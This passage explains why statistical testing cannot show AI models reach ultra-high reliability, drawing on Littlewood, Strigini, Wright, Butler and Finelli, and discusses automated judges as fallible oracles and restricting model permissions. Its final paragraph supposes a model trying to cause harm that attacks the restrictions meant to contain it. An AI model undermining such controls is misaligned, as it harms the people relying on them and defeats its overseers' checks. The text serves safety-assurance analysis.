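A second argument can even reduce confidence. In one example, the assessor starts 80% confident. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone would raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%. In this model, any program passes verification against a wrong specification, while a program that is good but imperfect almost never passes against a correct one. Successful verification therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.03% to nearly 4%. A wrong specification usually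 comes with a wrong oracle, so the clean tests become much weaker evidence.

Littlewood and Wright chose those figures by searching for odd behaviour, and they doubt that real experts would hold such beliefs. They also assumed the worst about what happens when the specification is wrong. A more robust pattern across their examples is that a second argument helped less as the correlation between the two underlying assumptions rose.

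The developer's benchmark scores and red-team results resemble the two arguments in this model. If one automated judge scored both, it corresponds to the oracle in each argument, and the red-team results add less assurance than they seem to. Having people rescore a sample would add more than another benchmark scored by the same judge.

### Failures too rare for testing

Some safety requirements are far too strict for testing to establish. Civil aircraft regulators ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

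They then calculate what a clean record can show. If an observer starts with no information about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours of operation without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Without a strong prior belief, an observer who has seen a system run without failure can give it an even chance of running for as long again. Showing an even chance of another billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 114,000 years. A strong prior belief can shorten this, but then most of the confidence comes from the belief rather than the testing. In one example, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours must essentially believe before testing that the system will last that long.

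Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in a 1993 paper on the infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical software. The reviewers of DeepMind's case apply the argument to AI, citing two 2025 papers by Bloomfield and Rushby. They write that safety assurance for systems that can cause severe harm typically requires failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this through black-box testing alone, which looks only at inputs and outputs. Even that rate might be too high for a widely used model, because at a billion requests a day it would mean about one failure a day.

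AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very large tests feasible. But they say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test harness and the oracle (the judge of each output) are completely trustworthy. Suppose a developer runs a billion prompts and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. If the model fails once in a billion prompts, the test would produce about one real failure among 100,000 false alarms, and the judge might also miss the real failure.

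According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for systems at its most demanding safety level, even though it recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Ordinary testing is still useful, because many failures that matter are common. If people send a model 10,000 malicious requests a day and it answers 2% of them harmfully, it gives 200 harmful answers a day. With 2,995 representative, independent tests and no failures, a developer could put a 95% upper bound of about ten harmful answers a day. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and what is generally known about systems of that kind.

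Other kinds of evidence, such as a developer's record with earlier products, can raise the limit, but usually not by much. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, that is 92%. This holds only if the next model resembles the last ten, and developers usually intend it to be more capable. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a long clean test supports a stronger claim than either alone, but one still well short of ultra-high reliability.

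Another response is to avoid needing such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the UK nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plant designers who needed greater reliability had to add separate safety mechanisms. An AI developer could restrict a model's permissions and access so that no single action can cause severe harm. The developer might then need to show only that the model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 tasks, which testing can feasibly show. The developer would also have to show that the restrictions still hold when the model misbehaves, since a model that is trying to cause harm may attack them first.
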